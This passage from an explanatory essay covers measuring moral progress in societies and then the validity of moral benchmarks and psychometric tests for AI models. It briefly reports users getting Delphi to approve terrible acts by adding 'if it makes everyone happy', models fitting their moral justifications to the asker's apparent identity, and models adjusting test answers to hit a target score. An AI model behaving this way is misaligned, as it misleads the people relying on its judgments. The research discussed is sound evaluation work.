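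1. Each country has a hidden level of respect for rights each year, which affects every score it gets. The estimate for one year is tied to the estimate for the year before.
2. Some scores come from the yearly reports. Others come from records of events such as genocides and mass executions, which researchers revise as they learn more about the past.
3. The difficulty of getting a good score from the yearly reports may change from year to year.
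4. The difficulty of staying out of the records of mass killing stays fixed, so these records anchor the scale.

With made-up numbers, where the log-odds of a good result equal respect minus difficulty, a country might look like this:

| | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for rights (hidden) | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty of a good grade from monitors | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of a good grade | 50% | 50% |
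| Difficulty of avoiding a record of mass killing | −3 | −3 |
| Chance of avoiding one | 95% | 98% |

The records of killings show that the country had improved, but someone who looked only at the grades and assumed that the difficulty never changed would conclude that it hadn't.

The whole improvement in this example depends on the chance of a rare event falling from 5% to 2%. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that the real model also depends too heavily on rare events, because it gives great weight to mass killings and discounts torture and political imprisonment. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they let every measure contribute equally, the trend disappeared. In a line-by-line rebuttal, Fariss says their critique contains many factual errors and offers little evidence that the monitors' standards have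 stayed the same.

Cingranelli and Filippov seem right about where the trend comes from. If the difficulty of the grades can change freely every year, we can use them to compare countries in the same year, but we can't learn much from them about change across the whole world. The raw scores aren't necessarily correct either, since treating them as constant assumes that monitors in 1980 and 2010 were equally thorough, which is hard to believe. There is good evidence that governments commit fewer mass killings, but weaker evidence that they torture fewer people. Moore similarly says that governments cut back on the worst abuses and monitors moved on to less extreme ones that are just as illegal.

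Standards can also loosen. In 2025 the State Department published much shorter reports that left out several kinds of abuse it used to cover. A researcher who scored countries on those topics would find fewer reported abuses, whatever the governments had done.

### When clear cases become rare

Monitors may raise their standards deliberately, but people also raise their standards without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals. Some were clearly unethical, such as asking participants to lick frozen human faeces. Others were borderline, such as giving people a plant as a cure for itching when it causes itching.

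For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it fell from a third to about 4%. As it fell, these students began to reject more of the borderline proposals. The same thing happened when people picked out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

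The reversal means that flat ratings could hide a decline as well as an improvement. In a country where abuses multiply, people may stop objecting to the milder ones.

Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad for concepts such as "aggression" or "prejudice" to widen in this way. In their experiment the change is hard to defend, since the students had learned nothing new about plants that cause itching. Outside the laboratory, people who no longer have to worry about massacres may have time to notice that solitary confinement is cruel too. Either way, the number of things people call unethical is a poor measure of how much wrongdoing occurs.

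### Does everyone think morality is declining?

Many people believe that things are getting worse, as we'd expect if people overlook improvement. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions asked of more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Respondents were no more likely to say so in 2019 than in 1949. Surveys in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007 gave almost the same result.

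To find out whether there had been a decline, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined answers to 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. The questions included whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before and whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in line. The answers barely changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them. Mastroianni told Nautilus that every year about 90% of people say others treated them with respect.

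"The illusion of moral decline" proposes that two biases lead people to believe morality is declining. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look worse than it is. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, and none in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Both predictions held up. On a scale from 1 to 7 for being "kind, honest, nice, and good", participants rated people in 2021 at 4.27, people in the year of their own birth at 5.13, and people 20 years before that at 5.14. In Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024), 533 new participants showed the same pattern.

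It is well established that people believe morality is declining, but less certain that this belief is an illusion. Astral Codex Ten objects that most of the repeated survey questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, and that one of the few older series shows a large change. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in 50 years, and the post questions how Mastroianni and Gilbert could have classed this as negligible.

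A finding that the year explains less than 1% of the variation in answers can't show that morality has held steady. People differ so much from one another in any given year that the year explains little of the variation even when the average changes by 15 percentage points. If the share of people answering yes falls steadily from 45% to 30%, the variance of the yearly averages is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of the individual yes-or-no answers is about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. The year therefore explains 0.0019 ÷ 0.234, or 0.8%, of the variation.

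People may trust each other less because they watch more news, so falling trust doesn't prove that they have become less trustworthy. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite a study that gives better evidence about behaviour. It found that people cooperated more in laboratory games in 2017 than in 1956.

Another explanation for the belief in decline, from Astral Codex Ten, is that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, working hard and staying chaste until marriage. Since then, American church membership has fallen from about 75% to 50%, and the share of men of prime working age outside the labour force has risen from 3% to 12%. By those standards, the decline is real. This explanation is plausible for vague questions about "moral values", but Mastroianni says in his newsletter, Experimental History, that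 people also report a decline in "kindness" and "honesty", which were virtues in 1940 too.

People don't report decline in everything. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59% of respondents said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same about gay people.

### How far concern reaches

The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016, measures moral concern for a much longer list of beings. Earlier researchers had followed Peter Singer in asking which beings are inside the moral circle and which are outside. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team doubted whether an in-or-out answer could capture something so complicated. On the full scale, people place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and forests, in one of four zones. An entity scores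 3 points in the innermost zone, 2 or 1 in the next two, and 0 outside the circle, so totals run from 0 to 90.

People with the same total can differ greatly in their moral concern. Someone who gives full concern to ten kinds of people and none to anything else scores 30, as does someone who gives everything on the list the slightest concern.

The scale is also too new to show whether circles have grown over the centuries. Attitude surveys go back further. In Gallup polls, American approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and was 68% in 2025. Some respondents probably say what they think is acceptable, but that can't explain a change from 4% to 94%, and a change in what people will tell a pollster is itself a change in social norms. A more serious limitation is that the surveys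 cover only what pollsters thought worth asking about at the time, so there are no 1958 figures for how much Americans cared about chickens, for example.

### Models of past centuries

Surviving texts offer some evidence of what people valued before opinion polls existed. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used historical texts to build language models that stand in for people of the past. They further trained versions of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on texts from each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st. They then asked the models 5,104 questions about morals and worldviews, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, and converted each model's answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

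Qiu and colleagues worried that AI systems trained on today's values would lock in today's moral mistakes, and they wanted a way to test methods that follow or predict how values change. On questions about worldview, their models of distant centuries mostly gave less similar answers than models of neighbouring centuries. On some basic moral questions, all nine models gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but all the models started as the same modern Llama, and any modern values left over from it would also make their answers similar.

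Some evidence supports that worry. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked experts to pick a real passage from 1905–1914 out of a set that also included three imitations by AI models. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time and the imitation by a modern model with extra training on period prose 30% of the time, so that model was fairly convincing but still distinguishable. Its extra training used only about 200 passages, far fewer than the ProgressGym models were trained on, so this is an indirect test. Qiu and colleagues also admit that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends.

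The texts have problems too. Nearly all are in English, and another AI model cleaned them and put the older ones into modern English. A sample labelled 1269 begins with a modern transcriber's note about italics. Even without these problems, the texts would mostly represent the few people who could write.

ProgressGym's "measure of progress" is how close a model's values come to those of later centuries. This scoring treats whatever came later as better, although Qiu and colleagues say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress. If people in the 22nd century brought back slavery, a model that predicted it would get a higher score. ProgressGym can test whether a method predicts changes in written values, but not whether those changes were improvements. It also didn't show that its forecasting methods work well. The highest score on the prediction task, 31.7 out of 45, went to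 a method that kept up with each century's values and made no forecast.

Training a model from scratch on old texts avoids leftover modern values. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used a model trained only on text from before 1930 to test the belief that morality is declining. They had 240 people in the US and Britain talk to either that model or a current one, and guess how it would judge things like a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. People who talked to the pre-1930 model lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. With the current model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

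Yakura and colleagues say that such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. The result may also have less to do with kindness than it appears. Participants probably encountered views about women and marriage that they found objectionable, and then thought less of the people who had held them. They would then be judging the past by today's standards, whereas Astral Codex Ten says older people judge the present by the standards of the past.

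### Murders and chickens

A single index of moral progress has to combine measures that move in different directions. Between 1992 and 2017, for example, the homicide rate fell by about 15%, while the number of land animals that people kill for food each year roughly doubled, to around 75 billion, most of them chickens.

Let *w* be the weight on animals and 1 − *w* the weight on homicide. A 15% fall in homicide adds 15 points, and a 100% rise in animals killed takes away 100, so the index changes by

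15(1 − *w*) − 100*w* = 15 − 115*w*.

This is zero when *w* is 15 ÷ 115, or about 0.13. The index shows progress if animals get less than 13% of the weight and decline if they get more.

The break-even weight also depends on the choice between rates and totals:

| Homicide | Animals killed | Change in each | The index rises if animals get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 people | Total | −15%, +100% | Less than 13% of the weight |
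| Per 100,000 people | Per person | −15%, +44% | Less than 25% of the weight |
| Total | Total | +17%, +100% | No weight works |

Percentages also don't show how many deaths are on each side. At the 1992 rate, about 548,000 people would have died by homicide in 2017, so the lower rate spared about 84,000 people that year. In 2017, people also killed about 37.5 billion more animals than in 1992, or roughly 450,000 for each person spared. If we weigh each death individually, the index shows decline if killing an animal counts for more than 1/450,000 as much as murdering a person. Someone who sees nothing wrong with killing chickens for food will give those deaths no weight, so their index will track only the murder rate.

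## Can tests with set answers measure the morality of AI models?

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words, and companies train it further to answer questions and give advice. It responds fluently to almost any questionnaire or dilemma in seconds, so researchers can easily and repeatedly give it the moral tests that psychologists built for people.

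### Models take the Defining Issues Test

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave seven models the DIT. The test's P score reflects how highly a test-taker ranks postconventional considerations. They used five of the original stories and wrote four new ones. In one new story, a meat-eating teacher in northern India can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he keeps his diet secret. Each story came in 48 versions, with the statements and possible answers in different orders.

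GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had an average P score of 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues give as typical for graduate students. Five other models scored like college students or average adults. GPT-3, an older model, scored 29.84, slightly below the average of 30.56 expected from ranking the statements at random.

That random baseline is a reason for caution about all these comparisons, because a P score of 30 could come from a teenager who cares a lot about loyalty or from a program whose choices don't depend on the story. In Rest's 1999 sample, ninth graders and college freshmen both averaged below the baseline. Those students presumably read the statements and often preferred other kinds of reasons, whereas GPT-3 frequently picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content.

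The comparison with graduate students is also fragile. No model beat the random baseline on two of the nine stories, one of them about an escaped prisoner. Without the prisoner story, GPT-4's average rises to 58.81 and the December 2022 version of ChatGPT reaches 56.44, which would also put it at the graduate-student level. The human norms come from the original stories, so they don't cover the four new ones.

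*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education and Development* (2023) reports a smaller trial with the 24-question short version of the DIT. ChatGPT scored 45.83, and the median for undergraduates was 50. The difference is one postconventional choice, 11 instead of 12.

Scores also depend on the language of the test. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey of the field, GPT-4 scored like a graduate student in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but ChatGPT and one of Meta's Llama models did no better than chance in Hindi. A person who took the test in a language they barely knew would also do badly, but that wouldn't show that they had become less morally developed.

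### Stated values and particular cases

Other researchers have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is based on a theory that people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, and it covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being."

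For *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers asked GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each question 50 times and scored the most common answer. GPT-3's answers tended to resemble those of conservatives. That result is interesting only if the answers are evidence of how a model handles particular cases.

People's stated moral values tend to match their judgments of specific cases. For example, someone who rates fairness as very important is more likely to condemn a student for copying a classmate's exam answers. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. In each run, a model filled in a questionnaire about its moral values and rated how wrong the behavior in 68 brief scenarios was. The researchers kept 189 runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

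For each kind of scenario, the questionnaire scores accounted for about 1% to 10% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 17% to 38% among people. Five irrelevant predictors would have accounted for about 3% by chance. Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models behaved like hypocrites, because the general values they endorsed barely predicted their judgments of particular cases.

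Calling the models "hypocrites" may be too strong, because the analysis treats every run of a model as a different person. People differ in how much they value fairness, but runs of one model differ largely by chance. If GPT-4 had called fairness very important and cheating very wrong in every run, its answers would have been consistent, yet the analysis would have found no correlation. The runs did vary somewhat. Claude's runs with higher purity scores rated every kind of scenario more harshly, including cheating and disloyalty, which looks more like general harshness than a set of values. So the study gives good evidence that the questionnaire works differently for models than for people, but weaker evidence that the models contradicted themselves.

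### Low sexism scores and sexist letters

Comparing different models avoids this problem. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires and paired each with a task that people might ask a model to do.

| Construct | Questionnaire | Realistic task | What raised the score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Stereotyped wording, such as praising women for warmth |
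| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in large US cities | Suggesting better-off areas to white users than to Black users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise people on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the value at stake, such as respect for authority |

They first measured reliability, the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. When they ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers.

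Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers far more. Someone who strongly disagrees will still choose "strongly disagree" if it moves from the top of the list to the bottom. But one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about what random answers on a five- or six-point scale would give. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. A researcher who used only one order would not have noticed that these models' scores depended mostly on the order of the options.

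Next, Jung and colleagues checked convergent validity. In people, sexism and racism tend to go together, people who respect authority are more inclined to see women as needing men's protection, and people who value fairness are less hostile to women. The models showed all three patterns, with correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. This is mildly encouraging, but none of the correlations is statistically significant, because with 17 models a correlation has to be above about 0.48 in size. Many of the models are also closely related, such as four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so they aren't 17 independent cases.

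The scores did not reliably match the models' behaviour. If the questionnaires worked, models with higher sexism scores, for example, should have written more sexist letters. Jung and colleagues found at best weak positive correlations between scores and behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for qualities like a "warm and generous spirit". Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to have lower racism scores but give more biased housing recommendations.

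The realistic tasks are also measures that can be questioned. Calling a warm letter sexist requires an argument (Jung and colleagues cite research on how such words affect hiring), and another AI model scored the advice on dilemmas. Each construct also had only one task, so some of the mismatch may come from the tasks. Still, anyone who wants to use a questionnaire score to decide whether a model is safe to write references needs evidence that the score is related to how the model writes them, and the best available evidence suggests that it isn't.

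### Why a human test loses its warrant

If validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, as Messick thought, then decades of research on people support only interpretations of people's scores, and researchers need to make a separate case for interpreting models' scores. There are two main reasons to expect that case to be harder to make.

One problem is that the tests are probably in the training text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four popular questionnaires, and found that models could recall the items, score them and adjust their answers to hit a target score. Emler's students could also raise their DIT scores by pretending to be radicals. But the students had their own views to report when they weren't pretending, and it is less clear what a model's own answer would be. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language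 Models* (2026) cites work on "moral mimicry", in which models fit their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

Researchers can reduce the problem of memorised items by writing new ones. Most models scored well on one of the new stories Tanmay and colleagues wrote, about whether to skip a friend's wedding to fix a software bug that threatens customers' privacy. So memorising stories can't fully explain the models' scores. Jung and colleagues also found that rewording statements changed the answers little.

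The other reason would remain even if every item were new. A questionnaire item is useful because the answer is linked to a trait, and researchers established that link by studying people. A man who agrees that women seek power by controlling men probably holds attitudes that also affect whom he hires. A model may reject the same statement because its developer trained it to reject blunt sexism, and that training may have no effect on which adjectives it puts in a reference letter. Jung and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of their results. In terms of Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, the training against blunt statements may cause the differences in the models' scores, rather than the attribute the test is named after.

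Even the usual checks are hard to repeat on AI models. Factor analysis needs a sample of individuals who differ from one another, and nobody knows whether one model counts as an individual or as a population of characters it can play. Jung and colleagues cite two studies in which factor analysis of models' answers to personality tests produced factors that didn't match those found in people.

### Whose answers are in the key?

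AI researchers have built their own tests, which usually compare a model's verdicts with an answer key. In ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, a model reads short scenarios and labels each one, for instance as "wrong" or "not wrong". Its score is the percentage of labels that match the key.

Hendrycks and colleagues paid online workers to write and label most of the scenarios, took others from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and dropped cases on which people disagreed. So the answer key records what a group of English-speaking internet users agreed on around 2020. Tanmay and colleagues point out that datasets of this kind carry their annotators' geographic, cultural and political biases.

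In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from crowd workers, to give a brief verdict on any action a user typed in. Its developers tested it on judgments they had held back from training. Users soon found that Delphi could give a favorable verdict on something terrible if they added "if it makes everyone happy".

MoralChoice (2023) has a more carefully limited answer key. About half of its 1,367 scenarios are clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian in the road. The rest are ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie, and have no correct answer to match. Shi and Scherrer, who helped create MoralChoice, report in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) that models tended to agree with human judgment in the clear cases. Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous cases, but a few large commercial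 models shared definite preferences.

### Can a key certify a model as ethical?

In a 2022 critique of Delphi, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that such systems turn descriptions of people's views into moral verdicts. "Most of our annotators thought this was wrong" is a fact about the annotators. When a model outputs "it's wrong", the output omits the annotators and their disagreements, and leaves no one accountable for the judgment.

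LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Benchmarks work for tasks like recognising faces because there is a fact about whose face is in the photo. The answer key for a moral benchmark would need to contain moral facts, and people who build one usually assume without argument that such facts exist and that they have found them. If the key contains opinions instead, a high score shows that the system agrees with the people who held them.

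LaCroix and Luccioni also think that AI researchers misuse moral dilemmas. Philosophers invented many of them to find out which features of a case matter to our judgments, and a dilemma can do that without an agreed solution. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. We can learn something about the participants from their choices, but a choice isn't correct just because most people made it, so a test shouldn't use the majority's choice as the right answer.

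Suppose that 60% of people would spare the passengers in some crash and 40% would spare the pedestrians. The test's answer key will list "passengers". A model that chooses the passengers every time gets full marks, while one that splits its choices as the public does gets 60%. The test therefore gives higher scores to models that exaggerate the public's preferences. MINT Research describes a study of 52 models on Moral Machine scenarios that found such exaggeration. GPT-4's preferences were close to absolute (above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1) where people's were moderate (about 0.6).

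Defenders can reply that nobody needs a complete theory of ethics to know that a driver should stop for a pedestrian. Every serious moral view implies the same answer, so an answer key of such cases doesn't depend on which view is right. A model that gets them wrong has a serious problem, and its developer ought to find out before anyone asks it for advice. On this view, failing the test counts heavily against a model, but passing it shows only that the model isn't bad in one obvious way.

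This reply seems right, and LaCroix and Luccioni could accept most of it, since they dispute the claim that a benchmark shows that a model is ethical. The easy decisions Swartwood suggests for testing people have the same use and limit.

A floor of this kind also depends on who decides which cases are clear. In 1800, many annotators would have found it obvious that a runaway slave should go back to his owner. Agreement falls quickly outside the clear cases. MINT Research reports that when researchers gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story 79.2% of the time, while Claude Haiku cleared that person 86.9% of the time. They can't both be close to the forum's own verdicts, but the closer model isn't necessarily the better judge, because the forum itself may be too harsh or too lenient.

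### Profiles instead of marks

Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady released in 2026, reports how often a model makes mistakes and which ethical approach it leans toward. It has 100 everyday scenarios, such as a head of sales demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Three AI models vote on whether each response is more consequentialist (putting the outcome first) or more deontological (putting duties and rules first).

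The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* summarises the results. Anthropic's recent Claude models leaned most towards duty-based (deontological) reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would have broken a deontological principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest error rate, 12.8%, but mostly avoided moral language and based their answers on what the user wanted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when told to reason as a deontologist or a consequentialist.

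A profile avoids part of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because nobody has to decide whether Kant or Bentham was right. Readers can choose which profile they prefer. The error rate, however, still requires someone to decide what counts as an error. Anthropic asks Claude, in its published guidelines, to meet standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones, which is some independent evidence that the honesty results are real.

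The labels may also overstate how much moral reasoning the models do. According to The Decoder, Grok carried out ethically charged requests with little moral reflection. A model that does whatever it's told will look consequentialist whenever the user wants to break a rule for a good result, even though it hasn't weighed any consequences. "Obedient" might describe it better. Similarly, a model that refuses anything risky will look devoted to duty when it might be more accurate to call it cautious.

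Another weakness is that the three models that vote as judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) come from three of the four companies whose models are being tested.

### Ethics scores and general ability

Many of these problems are common to AI tests in general. Alignment benchmarks, which include tests of values, made up 8.1% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Only 16.0% of all 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission is serious for moral tests because a gap of a few points between two models may be smaller than the change from listing the options in a different order. The review also found that 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. Exact matching suits arithmetic, but two people can reasonably give different answers to Dana's question.

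In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on what ethics benchmarks measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings, and checked which of the other 48 ranked the models similarly. If ethics benchmarks measure something distinctive, their rankings should agree with one another more than with rankings from tests of mathematics or law.

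Desai and colleagues used two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, and the rankings of AI models on these agreed more with rankings on tests of knowledge and reasoning than with each other. They also tried to predict whether an AI model would get a particular question right, comparing a statistical model that assumes one ability behind a pair of benchmarks with another that assumes two. For an ethics test paired with a capability test, assuming a second ability improved the predictions by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was the same for pairs of capability tests. For tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, the improvement was 0.062, so the method can detect when two tests measure different abilities.

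Two benchmarks are a small sample, and these two have different aims. Desai and colleagues left out MoralChoice's clear cases because the best models barely differed from the middling ones on them, as we'd expect for a minimum standard that most models now meet. The remaining half of MoralChoice has no right answers, so there was little reason to expect its results to agree with those from ETHICS.

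The link with general ability also has an innocent explanation, which is that a model that understands difficult text and knows a lot about the world will probably know more about what people consider wrong. People with larger vocabularies likewise tend to do better on the DIT. ETHICS may well be a fair test of that knowledge, but having it doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour. Ethics professors presumably have plenty of it, and they return library books no more reliably than other philosophers do.

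Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than being meant to measure the same thing. Rankings from benchmarks with AI judges were especially similar. A new moral test with AI judges could therefore agree well with other AI-judged tests partly because they are scored the same way.

Desai and colleagues suggest that future work could subtract the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks. Developers could do the same before they report moral improvement. For example, if a new model scores ten points higher on ETHICS, and its gains in mathematics and reading predict an increase of ten, none of the increase is left to attribute to better ethics.

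## Can the quality of an AI model's moral reasoning be scored?

An answer key can show which verdict a model gave, but not why. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana to talk to her spouse that evening. It may have weighed the daughter's happiness against the applicant who lost a place, or it may say "talk to your spouse" whenever a message mentions a marriage. Dana gets the same advice either way, but a chatbot that reacts only to the mention of a marriage would also give that advice to someone whose spouse is violent.

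In February 2026 the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* that distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the paper, repeats their comparison of performance without competence to a student copying a classmate's correct answers in an exam.

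The paper is partly a response to studies in which AI did well. Many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to the New York Times ethics column, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Joshua May, a philosopher there and one of Haas's co-authors, objects that calling this "moral expertise" assumes an ability that nobody has a test for.

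### A case that only looks like incest

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that models can imitate moral reasoning. Models have learned from most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so they can produce a convincing argument without having reasoned their way to it.

The suggested remedy is to write unusual cases where a guess is likely to be wrong. In one, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will genetically be the son's half-sibling, so a description of the case shares many words with discussions of incest, although nobody has sex with a relative. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest is probably reacting to those words. A better answer would address things that matter, such as whether everyone agreed freely and what the child will learn about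 it. However, one good answer proves little, and a case that has appeared in *Nature* will soon be in the training text.

Another difficulty is that every case involves many considerations whose importance depends on the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when you're planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want sets of cases that differ in a single detail. In Dana's case, researchers could change the name of the college, which shouldn't affect the advice, and then whether the daughter knew about the cheating, which probably should. They would also have to vary the format. UAB Reporter quotes the paper's report that some models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose an option or write a brief reply.

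The last difficulty is pluralism, the fact that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. The paper concedes that no clever test will solve this and suggests an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Pluralism also limits the single-detail method, because cultures disagree about which details are relevant. Everyone agrees that it doesn't matter whether something happens on a Monday, but not about whether a husband's wishes should count for more than his wife's. So these tests will be most convincing when every serious moral view treats the detail the same way.

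May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But without an adequate test, it is as hard to show that AI systems lack moral competence as to show that they have it.

### Finding what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks and scored each one separately:

1. Find the morally relevant features of a situation.
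2. Judge how important each feature is.
3. Explain why each feature matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short cases from published collections. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses, without being told which came from models, and chose the better one on each task. Kilov and colleagues used these choices to estimate a rating for each model, much as chess players get ratings from their games.

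| Task | Models that did significantly better than people |
|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Judging importance | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Explaining why features matter | GPT-4o |
| Reaching a clear judgment | Llama 3.3 |
| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task, though the models' leads were small. GPT-4o had the largest lead, in finding relevant features. A lead of that size implies that raters would prefer GPT-4o's response to the human one about 58% of the time. But the researchers had picked the best of four to six human responses for each case, so the models would probably have beaten a typical participant more often.

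The raters were also members of the public, and their agreement was modest. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) report in a revised version of the paper that, on average, 72% of the roughly 12 raters per comparison sided with the majority. Random choices would have produced about 61%. Style may have influenced the raters too. In *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments published by Google DeepMind, the length of a moral justification and its typos affected whether people agreed with it. People also agreed less when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

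Kilov and colleagues thought the published cases were too easy because the people who wrote them had already left out most irrelevant details. So for the second experiment they used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded words, kept irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time several of the models did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the morally relevant features.

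This result is worrying for anyone who wants to use a chatbot as an adviser, because people who ask for advice rarely know which facts matter. Dana might write three paragraphs about the family's holiday plans and mention in passing that her daughter has to accept the place by Friday. But 12 cases is a small sample, and all six models came out by early 2025. The much more capable models released since then might do better. There is some newer evidence of the same weakness. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

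### How MoReBench turns reasoning into a number

Hiring hundreds of people to compare answers is slow. With a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, an AI model can do the scoring instead. The most ambitious rubric for moral reasoning so far is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, and it works like this:

1. The researchers collected 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of them the model advises somebody, and in the rest it has to act.
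2. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, which made 23,018 in all. Each criterion was supposed to be something that most good answers would include, whatever they concluded.
3. The expert gave each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful.
4. A second expert reviewed the list and could change it.
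5. A model responds to the dilemma, and an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, decides whether the response meets each criterion.

In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas is about to gather data that could help treat people who are short of oxygen. Alex, the team's most reliable climber, has become slightly confused, an early sign of altitude sickness. Alex's friend Maya, the scientist, wants to go on. The table below uses four of the rubric's 20 criteria. Suppose a model weighs the research against Alex's health and tells the team to turn back, but never mentions how strong a climber Alex is.

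| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs at least two competing values | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Identifies Alex as the strongest climber | +2 | No | 0 |
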